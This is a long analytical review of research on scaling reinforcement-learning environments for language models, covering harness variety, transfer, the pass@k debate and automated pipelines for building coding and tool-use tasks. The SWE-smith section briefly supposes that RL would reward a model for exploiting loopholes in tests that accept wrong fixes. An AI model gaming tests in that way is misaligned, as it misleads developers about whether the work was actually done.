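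| Model and algorithm | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 21.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 billion, PPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 31.4 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| 30 billion, PPO | 31.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

With both algorithms, the smaller model trained on 18 harnesses slightly outperformed the larger one trained on a single harness. Zeng and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison with a bigger model. But the larger model uses so few of its parameters at a time that the comparison is a weak test of whether variety can replace compute.

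Almost all of the benefit appeared in unfamiliar harnesses. On one benchmark, the larger GRPO model scored 59.8% in the original harness after training only there, and 59.6% after training in all 18 harnesses. Training in all 18 raised its score from 48.1% to 58.6% in the unfamiliar combinations, and from 46.0% to 49.6% in Claude Code. This kind of variety could therefore help a company a lot if it sells its model to many software developers, but would not help if the company controls the only harness its model will ever use.

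The size of the advantage also depends on which single harness is the baseline. Bai and colleagues tried three others with the smaller model, and all three did better than the one in the main comparison. The average in Claude Code ranged from 28.6% to 36.1% across the four single harnesses, compared with 37.2% for the set of 18, so choosing a good single harness would have given most of the gain there. In the unfamiliar combinations, the set of 18 had a clearer lead, at 40.9% compared with 35.8% for the best single harness.

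Bai and colleagues treat harness scaling as separate from environment scaling. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, however, new tool names and new forms of feedback do change the environment, because they alter the model's possible actions and observations. By the same definitions, the best-known experiment on environment scaling, by Zeng and colleagues, arguably varied mostly tasks, because in all 400 of its environments the model reads a problem and writes an answer, and only the goal and the check change. The experiment shows that practice on many kinds of puzzle prepares a model for new puzzles, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can cope with unfamiliar software.

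### When more variety stops helping

More variety is not always better for a fixed amount of training. When Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model on all 243 harnesses, it did worse than when they trained it on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the combinations they tested on. The model probably got too little practice with each harness. A run allowed 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, or about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only 20 with 243.

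The number of environments is a poor measure of their variety, because the choice of harnesses mattered about as much as their number. Three harnesses that together covered every version of every component did roughly as well as 18 chosen at random. The three did slightly better on one benchmark, and slightly better or worse on the other depending on the test.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) also name diminishing returns as a key challenge for developers who simply keep adding environments, in their survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*. Zeng and colleagues saw no such limit up to 256 environments, when each environment supplied only about 200 problems over 400 steps. Their puzzles may share more skills with one another than the harnesses do, or the limit may lie beyond 256 environments.

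Zhang and colleagues discuss three reasons to invest in something other than more environments. Carefully improving existing environments may help more than generating new ones automatically, because unreliable feedback spoils training. Many products operate under stable rules, so new tasks in a single environment may be enough. Models may also learn quirks of synthetic environments that real software doesn't share. Zhang and colleagues largely accept the first two points, but they defend adding environments for models that must adapt to unfamiliar rules and for research on how models learn to adapt.

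The harness results support that narrower position, since variety helped when the rules changed and made almost no difference when they stayed the same. The programming results support it less well, because practice on several kinds of problem improved the mathematics scores even though the interface never changed. New kinds of task can evidently help even when the software around the model is the same.

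It is uncertain how much of this holds for the models that leading companies train. None of these experiments varied the number of environments for a model with more than about 30 billion parameters. The harness study found no clear trend with model size. Between the smaller and the larger model, the gain from variety fell from 9.2 points to 5.5 with GRPO but rose from 3.0 to 5.6 with PPO. The largest gains in these studies also came from comparisons with very narrow training, and leading developers moved beyond a single environment long ago. A company that already trains on thousands of environments should expect much less from adding another, unless it covers tasks that the others don't.

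## Whether the gains carry over to other work

The number of environments a developer needs depends on transfer, the extent to which practice in one environment improves a model's work elsewhere. Suppose customers want a model that can do 10,000 kinds of office work. If each environment teaches only one kind, the developer has to build 10,000 environments. If each one also prepares the model for 19 related kinds, 500 could be enough. Strong transfer therefore makes each environment more valuable but reduces the number the developer needs.

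Training on the puzzles that Zeng and colleagues built transferred somewhat to held-out environments, but in all of them the model only reads a problem and writes an answer. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, must also handle unfamiliar commands and responses.

### Large gains in one environment, small gains in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text-based environments. The models shop online in WebShop, answer questions with a search engine in SearchQA, craft Minecraft items in TextCraft, do household chores in ALFWorld, and move around a simple grid in BabyAI.

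Skills carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones within the same environment. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them before training. When they trained the model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on hard tasks. The effect was smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks from 10.4% to 21.1%, and training on hard tasks raised it to 27.0%.

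They then trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
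| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the model's score by about 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.3 points. Across both models, scores fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

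Some useful transfer doesn't show up in the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's score on WebShop by 18.5 points, more than it raised the model's SearchQA score. Both environments reward good searching. In the example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details.

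BabyAI practice, by contrast, cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the same practice raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

Much of the large gain within each environment probably came from learning the interface. ALFWorld, for instance, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so a model can improve enormously just by discovering which commands work, which doesn't make it better at planning or help it in a web shop.

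A developer can at least train a model in one environment after another without it losing much of what it learned earlier. Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft. It scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Models trained in all five environments in turn performed about as well as a model trained in all five at once, although they lost somewhat more of their skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Even if every skill needs its own environment, the work should grow roughly in proportion to the number of skills, because the developer doesn't have to keep restoring old skills.

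These results come from small 2024 models trained in one or a few environments. A model trained in thousands of environments may have learned to handle new interfaces in general, but Xi and colleagues did not test this.

### General tasks inside a computer

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report wider gains. They gave models a sandbox with a basic Linux system, Python, a command line and a file editor. They trained the models on general reading tasks based on encyclopedias, fiction, news, academic tests and trivia. The background documents were stored as files, often alongside irrelevant ones, so the models had to explore the computer to find what they needed. The researchers then tested the models on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents, instruction following and software repair.

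A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved in all of these fields when it worked in the sandbox. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% and its chemistry score from 49.3% to 63.3%, although the training data targeted neither subject. The average gain across the six fields other than software was 10 points. Practice in the sandbox mattered, because when Cheng and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks as plain text, its average score in the sandbox rose by only 2.4 points.

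However, the starting scores make the result look better than it is. Before training, the small model did worse in mathematics with the sandbox than without it, spending an average of 24 turns there without accomplishing much. After training, it needed seven. Part of the improvement therefore came from overcoming its initial difficulty with the sandbox. The trained model with the sandbox still scored about 6.4 points higher on average than the untrained model without it, which is a substantial gain.

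A more capable Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which could already use the sandbox well, gained only 2.3 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from long-document tasks, and its scores on biomedicine and instruction following fell slightly. Its software score rose from 45% to 48%.

The choice of training tasks made a large difference to the small model. This table compares four training sets, all used in the sandbox:

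| Training tasks | Average over six fields | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software engineering | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| General, documents in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| General, documents in files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

Training on software engineering tasks improved the model's ability to repair software and almost nothing else, while training on mathematics tasks improved its performance in nearly every area. This is some evidence against the idea that coding environments, which developers have in abundance, will produce general ability. But a model this weak probably failed most of the software tasks, so it may have had few successes to learn from, and a stronger model might have gained more.

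The two studies agree fairly well once we account for what each changed between training and testing. Cheng and colleagues changed the subject but kept the same sandbox and tools. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, that is mostly transfer to new tasks within one environment, and Xi and colleagues also found large gains in that kind of transfer. When the small model had to answer without the sandbox, its average gain shrank to 1.5 points, less than half the average that Xi and colleagues found in unfamiliar environments.

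This is still the best evidence here for broad transfer. Training the small model on the same tasks as plain text slightly lowered its average score when tested without the sandbox, so the improvement in its ordinary reasoning came from practice with the computer. People also do a great deal of paid work on computers, so a skill that carries over from one computer task to another may be worth more than one that carries over from shopping to household chores.

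### Whether RL adds abilities or brings out old ones

RL might also be unable to add new abilities. If it only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining, then pretraining and the compute spent on it limit what RL can achieve in any environment.

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the model's pass rate on a problem is p, then:

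pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k at a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

RL can raise a model's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while lowering its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 2% pass rate on each of ten problems. If training raises the rate to 80% on five of them and drops it to zero on the rest, the average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

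Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
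|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but when allowed 256 attempts, it solved fewer problems than before. After step 150, it improved mostly on the problems it had practiced on.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics set. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The pattern was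 the same in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because the answer has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. A program learning Go from scratch can find good moves by chance, but a language model that strays far from what it learned in pretraining mostly produces nonsense, which earns no reward. RL therefore reinforces approaches the model already uses. By contrast, when they examined a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, it did solve more problems at every k.

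Environments would still matter even if this is right. The untrained model in the table could solve 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the best-trained version solved 28% on the first attempt, so environments could help a great deal before pretraining became the limit. Customers also usually need one correct answer, and 256 attempts are of little use if they can't tell which is right.

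### The reply from longer training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL reported that prolonged RL enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model had missed despite extensive sampling. Zeng and colleagues later trained the project's 1.5-billion-parameter model on their 400 environments.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They calculate how much an average update changes the score that the model assigns to a possible next token v:

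change in score ∝ π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

Here π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, and the sum runs over all the other tokens u. Because the expression is multiplied by π(v), the probability of a token the model almost never chooses hardly changes, however good the token is. Early in training, common and fairly good choices therefore become more likely at the expense of rare and better ones, and the model can solve fewer problems. Once the common choices are about as likely as they can get, a rare choice that earns more reward can start to catch up.

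The second phase needs tasks on which the usual approach earns less reward than the rare one. If a grader only passes or fails an answer and the usual approach always passes, a better approach earns no extra reward. Longer training should therefore help most when the developer keeps supplying tasks that the model can't solve with its usual approach, so the limit depends partly on environment quality.

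*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports this idea. The researchers looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve and had a teacher give it a little guidance on a few of them, so that some attempts succeeded and RL had something to reinforce. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL. However, the guidance came from outside the model, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

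### What the studies from 2026 add

The clearest demonstration that RL can build something new comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one step at a time. They then used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter, rewarding only correctly formatted solutions that reached the right letter. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution was longer than the model's maximum answer length.

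The original model never solved any of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check the shortcuts, and most were valid. Training the model to imitate successful attempts produced many more invalid shortcuts, because the model also copied the mistakes in those attempts.

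The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which learned to simplify logical circuits. After RL, 16 attempts were enough for it to find valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that training had never required it to solve.

The original model knew every rule it needed but failed on the hard problems, largely because the researchers had limited the length of its answers. RL taught it shortcuts that combined steps it already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining and found that these shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had taught the model suitable procedures to compress. Their experiment counts against the view that RL adds nothing, but it also shows how much RL depends on pretraining.

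Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that need two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a film's director. They extended pass@k to count the number of searches allowed as well as the number of attempts. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. On a single attempt, the trained model scored 33.5% and the original scored 36.3%.

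Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but this conclusion rests on only six questions, of which the trained model gained five and lost one. If chance alone decided which model solved each of the six, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, where the training had no overall effect, the trained model gained three questions and lost three.

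*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, whose best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. But the untrained models that Yue and colleagues studied often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 16 may be too few to show the limits of the original model's abilities.

Short training runs still seem mostly to elicit abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward, judged by its single most likely answer. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and the researchers attribute a modest part of the gains from longer training to better reasoning.

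*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of RL depends on the task. RL makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, and may teach it something new on problems just beyond its reach. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Pretraining supplies the skills that RL can combine, so more pretraining compute should extend what environments can teach. However, nobody has shown that today's leading models are near the limit of what environments can teach them.

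### The bet on thousands of environments

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes the leading developers' spending as a bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters of the bet accept that models need vastly more practice than people do, but reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

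Patel argues that a domain must have checkable results and also be what he calls "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a repository. A program can also check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practicing the same purchase. Developers therefore need imitations of popular websites and applications, which currently take a lot of labor to build. He thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

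Patel's example is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the cause. He acknowledges that good visual material is also scarcer in pretraining data and that video quickly fills a model's context window.

The argument is stronger for work that nobody can repeat at all. A model can't run the same business, court case or election campaign a thousand times, changing one decision each time, and the result may take years. More compute doesn't help, because the developer has no repeatable task to use it on. RL in simulated environments could still help, but only if what the model learns there transfers to the real work. Patel doubts that the transfer will be strong enough, though he calls this an open empirical question. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short stretches of text may do worse on long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into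 it.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell specialized training datasets, starting with biology, is also pessimistic about transfer. He believes that language models generalize poorly and are inconsistent even at programming, according to The Decoder's July 2026 news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He expects AI developers to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. He also points out that most work is hard to turn into a gradable environment, because even when an expert's approach clearly works, it is difficult to know whether a different approach would have worked too.

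Chetan Rane, who heads product development for agents and RL environments at the data company Scale AI, takes a milder view. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalization, "but there are fundamental limitations". Kantrowitz's article, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), also reports that RL accounts for more than half of Scale's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

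Both men earn more if transfer is weak, because their customers then need separate data for every skill. But a seller of environments also needs some transfer, since customers would pay little for practice that helped only with the exact tasks it contained. Rane's position, that transfer exists but is limited, suits his business best, but that doesn't make it wrong. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, also thinks models are becoming more specialized, though with only about 40% confidence, according to The Decoder.

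None of them offers measurements. The experiments with the five text environments support their doubts about unfamiliar interfaces. But the sandbox experiments count against the bleaker view that every skill needs its own data, since reading tasks made a small model better at mathematics and chemistry. Patel himself expects much progress in computer use once models can write accurate copies of complex applications, because developers would no longer depend on people to build each one.

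## Whether models can build good environments themselves

Dwarkesh Patel's hopes for computer use depend on models writing the practice software themselves. If models could also write sound tasks and graders, a developer could use compute to build environments as well as to train models in them, and the middle claim would matter much less.

Models can already generate environments with little compute, but they produce faulty ones about as easily as sound ones. Extra compute therefore improves the quality of the environments only if some check reliably rejects the faulty ones.

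### Collecting tasks from programmers' past work

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the cloud-computing company Nebius, describes an automated pipeline that turns old bug fixes into tasks. The fixes come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report problems there as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests".

The team downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python. The first filter kept only accepted pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed between one and 15 files, and changed both the tests and the rest of the code. About 153,400 remained. The pipeline used the code change from each one as the reference fix and the new tests as the grader.

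Next, the software had to run. An old version of a project often needs old versions of other programs, and for earlier datasets, people had to work out which ones. Badertdinov and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, read files such as the project's installation notes and write commands to install it. If the commands failed, the model read the error messages and revised them. This produced working commands for at least one task in 31% of the projects. An agent that could run commands and see the results sometimes did better but used far more computing resources, so a developer could get more environments at this step by using more compute.

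The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the reference fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed afterward, and no passing test broke. The final set had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

Finally, a version of Qwen that had been trained on human reviews from SWE-bench Verified labeled each task for quality. The second column below shows how often its labels agreed with the reviewers' on 413 test examples. The third, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows how often a program would agree with the reviewers if it always gave the more common label.

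| Question | Model | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description clear? | 79% | 80% |
| Would the task take over an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Do the tests judge a fix correctly? | 67% | 56% |

The model was no more accurate than a constant guess when judging clarity, and only modestly more accurate when judging the tests. The pipeline attaches these labels to the tasks and lets users decide which tasks to drop.

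Running the tests before and after the fix shows that they fail on the broken code and pass on one particular repair. They could still reject other correct repairs. They could also accept wrong ones, as many of the tests in Liu and colleagues' audit did. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the description alone.

The method also leaves out other programming languages, changes that came without tests, and the 69% of projects for which no recipe worked, which may well include the most complicated ones. Although the pipeline runs without human help, people wrote every bug, description, fix and test it uses. The paper uses the tasks to compare existing models, not to train one, so it can't show how much a model would learn from them.

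### Planting bugs in working code

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work by first getting the current version of a project running and then breaking it on purpose. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes checking the installation. The human labor for all 128 projects came to about 20 hours.

They then created bugs in several ways. A language model inserted a bug into a function, or rewrote the function from scratch using its name and description, and these rewrites often had bugs even though the model wasn't asked to add any. A simple program made edits such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. A model also undid real pull requests, and some tasks combined several smaller bugs. A change became a task only if it broke at least one test that had passed.

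This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than three cents each. That total includes written descriptions for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Describing the rest at the paper's price of 2.54 cents each would add about $1,000, but the total would still be trivial compared with the price of hand-built tasks.

To compare bug types, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each type. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 507 successful attempts per type and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

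| How the bug arose | Candidates that broke a test | Typical lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model undid a real change | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |
| Model rewrote a function | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| Program made mechanical edits | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| Model inserted a bug on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |

The differences between the first three scores are well within the margin of error, which is roughly 1.7 points either way. Training on mechanical edits, which cost almost nothing, therefore improved the model about as much as training on reversed real changes. Asking a model for a bug gave the highest share of usable candidates but the worst training data, so a developer who chose a method by its yield would have chosen the wrong one.

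The small model, though, learned by imitating Claude's attempts rather than through RL. Claude had presumably fixed most of the bugs honestly, so any loopholes in the tests were unlikely to do harm, but RL would reward a model for exploiting them.

Planted bugs also cover a narrow part of programming. The model only has to restore behavior that used to work and that existing tests cover, and never has to build a new feature. This is an advantage in one respect, because tests of existing behavior are probably less likely to require a detail that the task description left out, a flaw that OpenAI often found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

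*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make planted bugs more realistic. It reverses real fixes to get examples of correct code turning into buggy code, then trains a model on these examples to insert similar bugs elsewhere. In an assessment of realism, bugs from its two versions were judged more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases. The mechanical edits suggest that a bug can be useful for training without being realistic, though realism is a reasonable goal.

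Researchers disagree about how planted bugs compare with real ones as training data. Yang and colleagues' model, trained on about 500 successful attempts at SWE-smith tasks, scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on about as many from SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues, scored 20.6%. But when *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) fine-tuned a model on each dataset under the same conditions, SWE-smith did slightly worse than SWE-Gym. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the models in the first used different agent software. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, but the small gap is weak evidence for that, and the conclusion favors the large new collection of real tasks that the paper presents.

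### When the model has to write the grader too

Both of these methods rely on tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. Most work outside programming has no comparable tests. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that browser and computer use have far fewer training tasks than coding, and its own pipeline supplied 900 RL tasks for browsers and 252 for desktop software.

Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models build their reasoning environments, but the results were flawed. The prompts were ambiguous. The problem generators were unreliable or slow, or produced problems that were invalid or too similar. The graders failed on answers written in unexpected forms. In particular, the models often struggled to find problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as integration, where an answer can be checked by differentiating it. The researchers therefore built all 400 environments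 by hand.

The paper describes the attempt as preliminary and doesn't name the models or count the failures. It appeared at a conference in 2026, so the models are most likely from 2025. It is useful as a list of what goes wrong, but it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

Many other teams have since automated more of the work. *SPADE* (2026) lists at least seven such projects from 2026, including one that turns ordinary web text into checkable tasks. One of the largest is *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance. Its environments are databases with tools for reading and changing them, such as an airline's booking system.

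An agent starts from a real product or service and searches the web for data to fill a database. A coding agent writes tools and tests for them. A model then creates tasks, either by running a chain of tools and writing a question that the results answer, or by writing a question and a program that solves it. Another agent attempts each task five times, and the pipeline keeps the tasks it solves at least twice.

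These checks are fairly loose. A tool only has to pass more than half of its own tests to be kept. The five attempts remove impossible tasks, but a wrong answer can pass if the agent makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the reference answer.

The pipeline produced 1,978 environments. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 18.4% on four tests of tool use without training on these environments, and 38.5% after training on all of them. The gains were smaller after the first 500 environments. About half of the increase in the average came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

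The environments can't be credited with the whole increase. The 18.4% matches the average of the original Qwen3 model in the paper's main results, and the trained model had learned by imitating 40,000 attempts from a ByteDance model before it practiced in the new environments.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service work, while GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that built the environments, scored 55.0%. This comparison doesn't show whether a model can build environments that train another model to outperform it, again because the smaller model had also learned from the ByteDance model's attempts.

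Dong and colleagues also had an agent study the trained model's failures after a round of RL and request new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Two rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on database work from 29.5% to 38.1%. The first round added 6.8 points and the second only 1.8, so the gains shrank rather than compounded, at least in this case.

### Training a model to write tasks

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, went a step further and trained the model that writes the tasks. It earned a reward when the practicing model succeeded on about half of its attempts:

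R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. The practicing model's success rate on the generated tasks started at 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while the required answers grew longer.

The model being trained, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, improved its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. That gain includes the effect of ordinary training on an existing dataset, which the original model had not had. A better-controlled comparison used tasks written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model. On a test of calling software functions, training with the adaptive method led to a score of 0.458, compared with 0.438 for training on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini. The gap is small, but it suggests that matching tasks to the learner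 can make up for using a weaker model to write them.

However, the reward measures difficulty and doesn't distinguish a hard task from a broken one. Suppose half of a batch of tasks have wrong reference answers and the practicing model solves every task correctly. The grader would record a success rate of 50%, and the task-writing model would earn the highest possible reward. The method therefore still needs a separate check on the answers.

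Such checks reject many environments. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four ways of generating environments each needed between 194 and 210 attempts to produce 100 that passed. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generated 1,118 imitation app environments for $302, and 82.65% of them passed the system's own verification. The researchers kept the latest version of each failed environment so that the model would practice on the same tasks as one trained in the real apps. A developer who didn't need matching tasks could discard the failures, because replacements cost only 27 cents each.

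Other builders keep people involved. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains models to use computers, people first recorded themselves using an application. A coding agent then built a replica, which the people and the agent revised together, typically three to five times, until it behaved like the original. A model wrote the tasks, guided by human-written examples. This process produced six detailed environments, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. That is far fewer than Agent-World's 1,978, but the builders were aiming for depth.

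Neither Dong and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested their output against hand-built environments. They compared it with other synthetic data or with models trained differently. The closest comparison under RL is Sancaktar and colleagues' programming study, in which model-written problems did at least as well as real contest problems. Model-made tasks can therefore match human ones for short programming exercises, and they come close for planted bugs. These studies don't show whether they can match human ones for imitation applications and business software.

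### How capable the builder has to be

In the Redwood Research post on RL scale-ups, Ryan Greenblatt sees no reason to expect the jump in AI progress that some people predict once models can build high-quality environments on their own. He argues that models will be able to help people a great deal before they can do nearly all of the work, so companies will get the benefit bit by bit. He grants that models generating their own training environments could accelerate progress, but he expects the effect to build gradually and had seen little evidence of it by 2025.

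He also guessed how capable a model would need to be. He supposed that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environment, but put three question marks after that estimate. On that assumption, a model would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected this in about three years, or around 2028.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability in these terms. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is necessarily shorter. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its current tests can't show whether any newer model has reached Greenblatt's mark.

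Progress has been faster than Greenblatt assumed. In the same post, he extrapolated that models would complete month-long tasks half the time within three years. That implies a doubling every six or seven months from the 214-minute time horizon that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives for GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.2 months. At that pace, models would reach month-long tasks in about two years instead of three, in 2027.

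OpenAI's account of its own systems fits his picture of partial help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its systems could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

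Even a model that passed Greenblatt's mark might not build environments reliably. Time horizons are measured on tasks with clear scoring, whereas a fault in an environment may show up only after another model has trained on it. An 80% success rate would also leave one environment in five faulty unless a good check caught the failures. AI agents are not yet thorough at such checks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents named loose tests as the main fault less than half as often as human engineers did.

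The record so far supports Greenblatt's view that automation arrives gradually. In early 2025, models were writing installation recipes and planting bugs. By 2026 they were also writing databases, tools, tasks and graders, though with loose checks. The builders of the more detailed environments still relied on people.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers made quick gains by building in their own understanding of the subject, but their systems later lost out to ones that relied on search and learning.

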